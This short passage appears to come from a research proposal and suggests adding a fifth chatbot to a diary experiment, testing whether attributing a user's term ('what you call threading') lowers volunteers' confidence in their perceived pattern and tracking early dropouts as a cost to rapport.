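The diary experiment with four chatbots could include a fifth that says "what you call threading". If attribution helps, volunteers who talk with it should become less confident in their pattern than those whose chatbot takes the same stance but says "threading" without attribution. Researchers should also record how many people in each group leave early, to show how much the more careful wording reduces rapport.
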